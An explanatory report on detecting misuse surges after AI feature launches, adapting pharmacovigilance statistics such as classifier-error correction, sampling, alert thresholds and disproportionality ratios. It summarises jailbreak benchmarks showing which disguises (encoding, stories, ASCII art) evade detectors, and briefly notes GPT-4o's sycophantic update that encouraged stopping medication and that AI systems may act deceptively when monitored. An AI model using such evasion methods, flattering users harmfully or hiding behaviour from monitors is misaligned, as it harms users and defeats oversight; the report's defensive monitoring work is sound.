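# Detecting misuse surges after AI feature launches

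## What a misuse surge is, and what drug safety offers

Companies that run AI assistants regularly add features such as image editing, voice or web browsing. After a launch, some people misuse the new feature, for example to commit fraud, harass others or make sexual images of people without their consent. Misuse here means using an AI system to cause harm or break the company's rules, and it does not include the system's own errors. A misuse surge is a rise in the rate or volume of misuse, beyond the expected level, that follows a launch. A developer needs to notice a surge quickly and then decide whether to limit who can use the feature or for what, roll it back to an earlier version, or withdraw it.

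Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. They approve a medicine on limited evidence, and some harms appear only after many people take it. Pharmacovigilance, the field that monitors medicines for such harms, has methods for spotting suspicious patterns of reports and for testing data repeatedly as they arrive without raising too many false alarms. To use these methods, an AI developer needs a count of misuse and an estimate of what it would have been without the launch.

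### Counts and rates

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that receives 1 million requests a day, of which its reviewers confirm 100 as misuse. The background rate is then 1 misuse per 10,000 requests, and the company should expect that rate to continue if a launch changes nothing. The company then adds a photo editor that lets users upload a picture and describe the change they want. A week later, the reviewers are confirming 300 misuses a day.

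If requests have meanwhile grown to 3 million a day, the rate is unchanged, but there is three times as much harm. If requests have stayed at 1 million, the rate has tripled as well. Chance doesn't explain the increase in either case, because a daily count that averages 100 usually varies by only ten or twenty. Both are surges, but they matter to different people. An engineer who wants to know whether the editor's safeguards work needs the rate, because a higher rate means that the product has made some abuse easier or has attracted different users. Whoever staffs the review team or responds to the people in the doctored photos needs the count, because more harmless requests don't reduce the harm to those people.

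So a company that watches only the rate can miss a tripling of harm. If it watches only the count, it will raise an alarm every time a product becomes popular. The choice of denominator can also hide a high misuse rate in one feature. Suppose that only 100,000 of the 3 million requests went to the photo editor, and that 150 of the 300 misuses happened there. The rate would still be 1 misuse per 10,000 requests for the assistant as a whole, but 15 per 10,000 for the editor.

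People who track prescription drug abuse know this problem well. Iwanicki, Severtson and colleagues (2016), in *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics*, compared immediate-release opioid painkillers with extended-release ones, which often contain more of the drug per tablet. American doctors prescribed the immediate-release kind 12 to 16 times as often. In one quarter in late 2015, calls to poison centers about people taking the drugs to get high were 4.6 times as frequent for immediate-release opioids, per head of population. The same calls were 2.8 times as frequent for extended-release opioids when measured per prescription, and 1.4 times as frequent when measured per gram of drug dispensed. Regulators had concentrated on extended-release products, and Iwanicki and colleagues thought that they had neglected the larger group of people at risk.

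The case of 300 misuses in 3 million requests has a close parallel in French data on "doctor shopping", which means collecting overlapping prescriptions for one drug from several doctors. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* (Soeiro, Lacroix and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctor shopping for the opioid oxycodone tripled between 2010 and 2016. It rose in line with exposure, the amount of use, as the number of patients receiving oxycodone went from 67,838 to 212,753.

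### What looks like a surge

Growth in use is the most common cause of false alarms. Suppose the company opened its assistant in several new countries in the week of the launch, and traffic would have tripled even without the photo editor. Then 300 misuses in 3 million requests is expected, and the launch caused no surge of either kind. If people came for the editor, the launch caused the 200 extra misuses a day, even if the rate didn't change.

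A change in detection can look like a misuse surge even when users' behavior hasn't changed. Developers find much of the misuse of their products through classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests but miss some misuse and flag some harmless requests. If a better classifier goes live on launch day, flags jump and reviewers confirm more of them, though users may be doing exactly what they did the week before. A new "report this image" button similarly increases complaints. Running the new classifier on last month's logs, if the company kept them, would largely show whether misuse had increased.

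A model can also behave badly without being misused. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the episode to argue for collecting users' reports systematically. A misuse monitor would have found little, because most of the people affected were using the product as intended. The distinction is not always clear, though, since some users set out to provoke the worst answers they could get and then posted them.

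Public anger is harder to classify, because it sometimes accompanies a surge and is sometimes taken as evidence of one when nobody has measured it. Outsiders did attempt counts in the case of Grok's image editing, around New Year 2026. Dai and colleagues point out that social media favors problems that are easy to make funny or inflammatory, and that failures affecting few users may never spread. They also describe an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum, in which accounts of using it for therapy or companionship appeared to increase after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have seen this almost as it happened, but could not have known how common such use was without usage data. An outcry is best treated as a signal, meaning a sign of possible harm that justifies an investigation but does not prove a cause.

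Tallies of AI incidents have the same weakness, because they have no denominator. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's figures of 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. That may be right, but the number of people using AI also grew over those years, so the figures cannot show whether a given amount of use became more dangerous.

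### Why tests before launch do not settle it

Before release, a company can hire testers to attack the photo editor. They can find, for example, that it will undress a stranger in a photograph if the request is worded a certain way. But the amount of misuse also depends on how many people try to exploit that weakness, which the company can't observe until the public has access to the editor.

The people who use a feature after launch may also differ from those the testers had in mind. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, compare this with drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved purposes or to groups the trials barely covered, where side effects are nearly impossible to foresee. They add that developers design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. Before 2005, the French product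 information for the antidepressant tianeptine listed no potential for abuse, because the data available at approval had shown none. But when researchers ranked antidepressants by how much of each drug patients obtained through doctor shopping, tianeptine came first, close to sedatives with a well-known abuse problem.

Testing can also miss misuse that combines tools. The photo editor may behave well by itself, but the assistant can already search the web, so a user can now find a classmate's picture and alter it within one conversation. A tester who tried only the editor would never have seen that. Outside developers who adapt a general-purpose model further widen the range of possible misuse. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that these developers can unintentionally weaken the model's safety features or enable misuse.

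Misuse techniques also spread. One person finds a wording that gets past the refusals and posts it, and by evening thousands of others are pasting it in. The population of attackers has changed, even though the model is the same one the testers approved. Williams and Scurrell observe more generally that testing before release is episodic, while users and hostile tactics keep changing afterwards.

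### The drug-safety sequence

Medicine has a version of this problem, because drug trials are often too small to reveal rare reactions. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies during a drug's development generally involve no more than 3,000 people, who tend to be less varied in age and in other illnesses than the eventual patients. If a reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, which is also the photo editor's background rate of misuse, a trial of 3,000 people would produce 0.3 cases on average and would have about a 74% chance of producing none (0.9999^3,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction.

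Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. In the United States, this practice grew partly out of a disaster in which more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Gailmard and colleagues recount.

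Today, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected drug reactions. When an agency receives more reports pairing one drug with one reaction than it would expect, its staff treat this as a signal and investigate whether the drug caused the reaction. They check whether the reaction began after the first dose and whether the patient was taking something else. A doctor may stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away or, more rarely, give it again to see whether it returns. Assessors grade the link from "certain" down to "unlikely", with a separate category for cases that nobody can assess. The regulator generally waits for this assessment before changing the label, restricting the drug or taking it off the market. Balendran and colleagues stress that investigation also protects useful drugs from removal over harms they did not cause.

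Part of this looks easier with software. The company can switch the photo editor off for some users within minutes and see whether their misuse falls. Switching it back on to see whether misuse returns is less attractive, because any new misuse would harm the people in the photographs. A fall may also be hard to interpret if the abusers have moved to another feature or another company's product.

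### Waiting for reports and searching records

Passive surveillance relies on people to send in reports. It is cheap and can reveal harms nobody thought to look for, but it misses harms that people don't report, and the reports usually don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. The FDA's main database of this kind was FAERS until March 11, 2026, when the FDA moved its data to a successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

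In active surveillance, investigators search records kept for other purposes, such as insurance claims, and count both the people who received a product and the people who fell ill. American researchers began trying this for vaccines in the 1980s because of the limits of passive reports. The resulting project, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, started with children under six in four health plans, as *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes. Because the researchers knew who belonged to each plan, they could estimate how often an illness followed a vaccination. For drugs, Congress ordered an active system in 2007. The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative in May 2008 with a mandate to cover 100 million patients, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). Sentinel supplements passive reports rather than replacing them.

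An AI developer that keeps logs has a nearly complete record of exposure, which drug regulators had to spend years assembling. It can also search that record. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations with its model Claude into clusters to reveal unexpected kinds of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats monitoring of inputs and outputs as a second line of defense against misuse, after the safeguards built into the model. The logs don't record outcomes, however. They may contain the request to alter a classmate's photo, but the bullying happens on another platform or in a school corridor. The developer depends on reports to find out about it, and a victim who never learns where the picture came from has no reason to send one to the company that made the editor.

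### Who proposed the transfer to AI

The medical version is called "algorithmovigilance". Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, traced the term to a meeting in Portland, Oregon, where someone asked how the field would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He answered that it would need something akin to pharmacovigilance, Healthcare Innovation reported. By December 2019 the term was the title of a panel, described in the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019). In a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, Embí set out the idea for health care algorithms, whose performance shifts with new data, settings and users, and which can turn from helpful to harmful without anyone intending it.

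Balendran and colleagues developed the parallel between drug safety and AI in 2024, covering evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabulary, the assessment of causes and the publication of known harms. As an equivalent to stopping and restarting a drug, they suggest reproducing the error and removing components of the system one at a time. Their examples are medical, but they hope the lessons will apply in other fields. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined the agency as a model for regulating AI generally, and criticized existing oversight for relying on under-resourced regulators and investigative journalists to uncover harms after they occurred.

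Proposals for reporting harms from general-purpose AI multiplied in 2025. Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran sequential tests, which analysts may check repeatedly as data arrive, on reports of harm (*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, 2025). Using vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, they identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm with a fraction of the data that earlier researchers had used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) used nine case studies to work out who should report what to whom. Gailmard and colleagues proposed mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest.

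Much of this work, including some of the newest, concerns systems that fail people who use them in good faith. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyzed real conversations from four countries and found that the share of high-risk ones rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. This rise is worrying, but it concerns bad answers to honest questions, not misuse. The paper also notes that health advice from chatbots has no layer comparable to pharmacovigilance. Gailmard and colleagues are something of an exception in expecting reports to expose patterns of misuse.

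The difference matters for the statistics because people who misuse a photo editor may hide it and may read forums to learn how others escaped notice, while a patient with a rash usually has no reason to hide it. The better precedent is therefore a smaller branch of drug safety, the surveillance of deliberate abuse, which the French call addictovigilance. Soeiro and colleagues describe what it monitors as "hidden by nature" and therefore recommend using several sources of data at once. American researchers have applied similar surveillance to a drug launch. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* followed a new opioid through its first three years on the market, counting abuse cases alongside some 604,000 prescriptions.

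The French work on buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, also includes an intervention. In one part of southeastern France, patients obtained 18.7% of the quantity dispensed in 1999 and 2000 by doctor shopping, and 8.5% of patients accounted for nearly half of that. In 2004 the health insurer began asking patients on extreme doses to choose a single doctor and a single pharmacist. This restricted a small group of heavy abusers and left the drug available to everyone else. The share obtained by doctor shopping fell from 21.7% that year to 16.9% the next, while the number of patients in treatment held steady. This before-and-after comparison covered one region and had no control group, so the drop may have had other causes.

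## How developers count misuse

The French researchers could count doctor shopping directly from overlapping prescriptions in prescription records. An AI developer's logs contain the requests, but a person or a program has to judge which ones are misuse. Developers can get these judgments from several sources, which differ in speed and in what they miss.

| Source | What it covers | How soon it arrives | What it misses |
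|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | Every request the classifier screens | Within seconds | Misuse in an unfamiliar form |
| Random samples judged by people or models | A small share of all requests | In about a day | Very rare misuse |
| Summaries of grouped conversations | Patterns across many conversations | Whenever staff run the analysis | Single extreme cases |
| Account bans | Users the developer has caught | After a decision; public totals come months later | People who use a new or stolen account |
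| Reports from users and victims | Harm outside the product | Hours to months after the harm | Harm that nobody notices or can trace |
| Outside researchers | Public posts and public apps | Days to months after the harm | Private use |

### Classifier flags

The number of flags is usually the first count to change after a launch, and it is easy to misread. Before the photo editor launches, the assistant receives 1 million requests a day, and reviewers confirm 100 of them as misuse. Suppose the reviewers have time to check only some of the flags, and the true number of misuses is 1,000 a day, or 0.1% of requests.

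The classifier flags 90% of misuse (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9% of harmless requests (its specificity). Each day it flags 900 of the 1,000 misuses and 999 of the 999,000 harmless requests. That is 1,899 flags, or about 0.19% of requests, and only 47% of them are correct. If reviewers check 211 of these flags at random, they will confirm about 100 misuses.

After the editor launches, people ask it to smooth their skin or remove a stranger from a beach photo, and the classifier mistakes more legitimate requests for abuse. Its specificity falls to 99.7%. Misuse and traffic haven't changed, but false flags triple to 2,997 and total flags double to 3,897. Only 23% of flags are now correct, so the reviewers, who still check 211 a day, confirm 49 cases of misuse. Misuse would therefore seem to have doubled if measured by flags, but halved if measured by confirmed cases.

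### Estimating misuse from flags

If the company knows how often its classifier errs, it can work backwards. Call the true share of misuse θ, the sensitivity r, and the false-positive rate f, which is 1 minus the specificity. The share of requests that the classifier flags, p, is then rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

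θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Before the launch, this gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, the correct rate of 0.1%. After the launch, it gives 0.1% again if the company uses the new false-positive rate of 0.003. With the old rate, the company would get 0.32% and conclude that misuse had more than tripled.

So the company must measure the error rates again on the new traffic, and when misuse is rare this takes a lot of labeling. A check of 10,000 harmless requests before the launch would turn up 10 false flags on average, but chance could easily make it 5 or 15, which would put the estimate of misuse at 0.16% or 0.04%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used a language model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.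 The study avoided this by applying the correction only within a subset of reports where apparent cases were about a thousand times as common.

Corrections can be large even for common problems. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs, and correcting for its errors reduced the figure to 5.0%. The formula also can't recover misuse when a classifier flags nothing, because it then gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer conversations in which an automated judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. If the photo editor produces no flags in its first week, the classifier may be unable to read images.

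### Why a daily random sample is needed

A better check is to judge a random sample of all requests, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Such a sample includes misuse that the classifier misses, and changes to the classifier don't affect it. The company needs to draw a new sample every day, starting before the launch, because both the users and the classifier's error rates may change on launch day, and a sample from last month wouldn't show that.

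Misuse is again hard to measure because it is rare. A sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 10 misuses, so the estimated daily total would be 1,000 with a standard error of about 320. The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of requests by sampling a larger share of the flagged ones. Suppose it judges 500 of the 1,899 flagged requests and 9,500 of the rest. It will find about 237 misuses among the flagged requests, each counted as 3.8 in the estimate, and about one among the others, counted as 105. The estimate still averages 1,000, but its standard error falls to about 110.

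*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system oversamples content that many people saw or that a separate model rated as risky, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. At the same labeling cost, its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. If the risk model gets worse, the estimates become noisier but not biased, whereas a worse classifier can make raw flag counts look like a surge.

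The labels can still be wrong. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which takes about a fifteenth of the time that human review took. If a labeler mistook one harmless request in a thousand for misuse, it would mislabel nine or ten of the 9,500 unflagged requests in the photo editor's sample. Each would stand for 105 requests, so the estimate would roughly double. People can check ten requests in a few minutes. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, staff rerun the labeling on the same sample and send the cases that most affect the estimate to experts before they accept the change as real. Dobi and colleagues treat upward jumps as suspect because labeling errors tend to inflate estimates of rare violations.

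### How well detectors perform in tests

Public tests suggest that a specificity of 99.9% is optimistic. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested detectors with a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark has 990 prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and the harmful ones cover 11 kinds of harm. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. These were made by encoding the text, wrapping it in a story or having another model refine it. The paper compared five specialized detectors with general models such as GPT-4, which were just asked whether each prompt was harmful.

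The general models did better overall than the specialized systems. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialized system, NVIDIA's NeMo, wrongly flagged 19% of harmless prompts. Another, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests. (The paper's main table appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by its separate results for each kind of harm.) LLM Guard seems to have detected the style of jailbreaks rather than their harmful content. Even GPT-4's error rate would be a burden at scale. At the photo editor's company, it would produce almost 15,000 false flags a day, and only about 1 flag in 18 would be correct.

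*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, June 2026) reported on 33 systems from 17 developers. On ordinary harmful requests, the best specialized detectors had caught up with the best general models, and specialized detectors typically ran about five times faster. One specialized detector, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. That result doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. At a million harmless requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false flags daily.

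When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into jailbreak wording, the median specialized detector flagged 50% of them and the median general model flagged 14%. These flags could easily produce a false surge when a new jailbreak spreads, because some people will paste it in front of a harmless question to see whether it works. A company might reasonably count these attempts as breaking its rules, but it should not count them as harm.

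Replacing a detector can also make misuse appear to fall. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while catching about as many real attacks. A developer that switched between them on launch day could see fewer flags even if misuse had not changed. Flag counts can also miss many attacks written in ASCII art, where keyboard characters form pictures of the letters, because 17 of 19 detectors caught fewer than half of these requests.

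These results are only a rough guide to the photo editor, because both benchmarks used text and neither used real traffic. Mariaccia and colleagues also had no access to the monitoring systems that large developers run in-house, so their findings are weak evidence of how well those systems work. They found that models often answer requests they classify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer should therefore count refused and completed requests separately, since a refused request to undress someone in a photo produces no picture.

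### Finding misuse that nobody listed

Classifiers mostly look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already described. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anthropic's Clio doesn't need such a list, because it groups conversations using model-written summaries that leave out personal details, and a model then describes each group. To protect privacy, Clio discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). The same study examines how such information can still leak.

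Anthropic drops some of these protections when it looks for misuse. According to *Clio* (2024), safety staff can see small groups and trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few people have access. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged each one separately would not have flagged any of them. But the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

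Clio can also expose a classifier's mistakes. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two generally matched, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group of role-plays on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

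Such groups are better for discovering a new kind of misuse than for measuring its growth. Clio can miss a single extreme case, and the researchers recommend further checks before acting on its results.

### Account bans

Several developers publish enforcement figures, which can change for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Misuse may have grown over those eighteen months, but the increase could also reflect more users, better detection or banned users opening new accounts more often. The stated grounds for bans have also widened from violations of the usage policy to include other rules, including the policy on which countries Anthropic serves.

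Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed, compared with 4% in late 2024. These figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because only a small minority of banned users appealed, and those who did probably had better cases than the rest.

Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material are more informative because the company separates them by detection method. A page that appears to be Anthropic's for the first half of 2025 mentions only hash matching, which compares uploaded files with a database of known images. Anthropic's page for the next six months also mentions classifiers, which can find new images. In the first half of 2026, the company made 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material, including 12,614 from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier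 for new images. A reader who saw only the total might interpret those 2,018 reports as growth in abuse, though Anthropic would have missed many of them with its earlier method.

Another weakness of counting accounts is that the account holder may not be the person misusing the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' AI access keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A single ban may also represent one doctored photo or thousands.

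### Reports from users, victims and researchers

These counts include misuse such as altering a classmate's picture only if a classifier or reviewer recognizes the request. Reports can reveal some of the cases they miss. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of automated detection and user reports for services covered by the Act. The most developed proposal for using reports is aggregated individual reporting, by Dai and colleagues.

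Dai and colleagues propose that people affected by a particular system report what happened to them. An administrator combines the reports over time to see whether they form a pattern, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, an organization that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. In their example, ChatGPT users could send OpenAI a transcript with a note, and OpenAI could restore an earlier model if the reports showed widespread dangerous behavior. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

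For the photo editor, the reporting form would have to accept reports from people who have never used the assistant, because the victims are often not users. It should also ask when and where the picture appeared, so that staff can look for the request in the logs. The number of reports will still depend on how many people have heard of the form, which publicity can change quickly.

Other companies sometimes see the harm first. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. This is common because people who misuse AI rarely stay on one platform and may use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Each company then sees only part of the operation.

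Academic researchers can count whatever is public. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes GPTracker, a program that collected more than 750,000 customized versions of ChatGPT from OpenAI's public store over eight months and tested how they behaved. Its creators used automated scoring and manual checks to find thousands that broke OpenAI's rules. But they counted apps, so the result doesn't show how many people used them. Researchers who sampled Grok's public image posts around New Year 2026 came closer to measuring misuse itself, because they could count the pictures.

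### Use the developer cannot see

Developers need access to requests to flag, sample or summarize them, and they often lack it. Anthropic excludes some organizations from Clio because it has agreed not to retain their data. If the photo editor's company made similar agreements with business customers, its daily sample would leave out those customers' requests, and a surge in misuse among their users could go unnoticed.

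*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems of this kind from three workshops and 87 papers. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When another company builds an app on a developer's model, the developer may learn how people use the app only if that company monitors them and passes on what it finds. Privacy law or promises to customers may prevent that company from sharing its logs. A workshop participant called open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract," and there may be no central record of their use at all.

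The report is less helpful on misuse itself. Rao and colleagues place misuse under security monitoring, but the only barrier they list as specific to that category concerns AI systems rather than their users. They note that a system may behave deceptively when it detects monitoring. They discuss terms-of-service violations under legal compliance, where they find that organizations do little tracking. One participant said that many organizations don't check whether others have adapted their models to produce child sexual abuse material.

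Participants in the report asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring really had to be continuous, and whether to schedule it by the calendar or around particular events. The report records these questions but doesn't recommend a schedule. Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly appeared. A product launch is easier to monitor than most events because the company chooses the date and can start measuring the background rate weeks before.

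### What developers disclose about their monitoring

Developers' threat reports describe individual cases in detail but give little idea of how common misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations ranging from Russian espionage to fake dating apps, but states that these are the most notable cases and "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned over a year for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Such reports can alert other companies to a new technique, but they can't reveal a surge because the number of cases depends on what investigators looked for and chose to publish.

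The clearest account of monitoring after a launch concerns Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The company used Claude to pick out conversations involving this feature, then ran Clio on a large sample of them. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against accounts that had broken the rules. *Clio* describes this work briefly and gives neither a misuse rate nor the time it took to find a problem.

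No AI developer appears to have published a statistical rule for when a rise in misuse should trigger an alarm, or figures on how long it takes to detect one. Pinterest has published a rule that would be fairly easy to adapt. The company averages its daily estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system alerts the person on call. Pinterest sets each threshold at the smallest change it could expect to detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison. For three kinds of violation, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the thresholds were between 5% and 6.5%.

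For the photo editor, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 16% with the uneven sample of 10,000 requests, and about 47% with a simple random sample of the same size. If misuse tripled on launch day, the seven-day average would rise by 29% after one day, which would set off the alarm with the uneven sample. A 20% rise in misuse would take six days to cross the same threshold. These figures ignore labeling errors and assume that one day's error is unrelated to the next, though Dobi and colleagues caution that this is often untrue. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each comparison, so a company that repeats the test every day will eventually have one.

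## Comparing reports across features: disproportionality analysis

Pinterest can set its thresholds because its daily samples show how common each violation is. Complaints from users and victims don't provide that estimate. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects, so they compare the reports with one another, as Bizimungu, Sabbe and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals*. This method, called disproportionality analysis, requires only the reports. For example, if rashes make up 10% of the reports on one drug and 2% of the reports on all other drugs, the difference is worth investigating.

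### The two-by-two table

Suppose the company with the photo editor receives 2,000 reports of misuse in the month after the launch, 200 of them about the editor. Staff want to know whether the editor has a particular problem with sexual images of real people made without their consent. They sort the reports by feature and by type of harm.

| | Sexual images without consent | All other harms | Total |
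|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other features | c = 60 | d = 1,740 | 1,800 |
| Total | 90 | 1,910 | 2,000 |

Staff count each report in only one cell. If a victim reports both a sexual image and harassment in the same complaint, it goes in a and not in b. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to Dutch reports of drug reactions. Staff also need to merge duplicates, because a student, a parent and the school may each report the same doctored picture of the student.

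### Three measures

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It is the harm's share of the reports on the new feature, divided by its share of the reports on everything else:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For the photo editor, the ratio is 15% divided by 3.3%, or 4.5. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this measure using Britain's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

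The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds that a report concerns a sexual image are 30 to 170 for the editor and 60 to 1,740 for the other features:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

This gives 5.1. The two ratios are nearly equal when the harm makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. Analysts can calculate a confidence interval for the odds ratio by hand:

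95% interval = exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the square root is 0.238, and the interval runs from about 3.2 to 8.2. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the 30 reports in a, so collecting more reports on other features would barely narrow the interval. A common rule is to investigate when the lower limit is above 1.

In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004), Rothman, Lanes and Sacks preferred the odds ratio because analysts can treat the reports as a case-control study, with reports of other harms as the controls. Under the right conditions, the odds ratio then estimates how much the product multiplies the risk of the harm being studied. One condition is that the product does not affect the control harms, which is doubtful for a photo editor because people can also use it to forge receipts or identity cards.

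The third measure starts from an expected count. The editor accounts for 10% of all reports, so if feature and harm were unrelated, it should also account for about 10% of the 90 reports of sexual images:

Expected = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 200 × 90 / 2,000 = 9

N is the total number of reports. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports. For the editor, it is log₂(30 / 9), or about 1.7. An IC of 0 means the observed count equals the expected count, and each increase of 1 means the ratio doubles.

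The editor has 3.3 times as many reports as expected, which is lower than its PRR of 4.5 because the expected count includes the editor's own reports, whereas the PRR compares the editor only with other features. This also limits how high the information component can go. If a new feature drew half of all reports, its observed count could never be more than twice the expected one, even if every report of the harm concerned that feature. The measure therefore becomes less useful as a new feature's share of all reports grows.

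### Small counts and shrinkage

All three measures can be very misleading when there are few reports. Suppose the assistant also has a calendar feature that receives only two reports in the month, one of them about election fraud, which people reported 20 times across all features. The expected count is 2 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.02, so a single report is 50 times the expected count. The information component is 5.6, which would put the calendar far above the photo editor on any list of problems.

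The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data toward the value for no association. A simple version, used in *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, adds half a report to both counts:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The calendar's score falls from 5.6 to 1.5, while the photo editor's barely changes, from 1.74 to 1.68. Analysts generally also want the lower limit of the 95% interval to be above 0. The photo editor's is above 1, but the calendar's is about −2.

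The information component comes from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring program. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) applied it to a database of nearly two million reports from 47 countries. An expert panel had been searching this database for new signals while about 35,000 reports arrived every quarter. Despite the paper's title, the method is close to the arithmetic above. Its estimate starts at no association between drug and reaction, and moves away from that only as reports accumulate.

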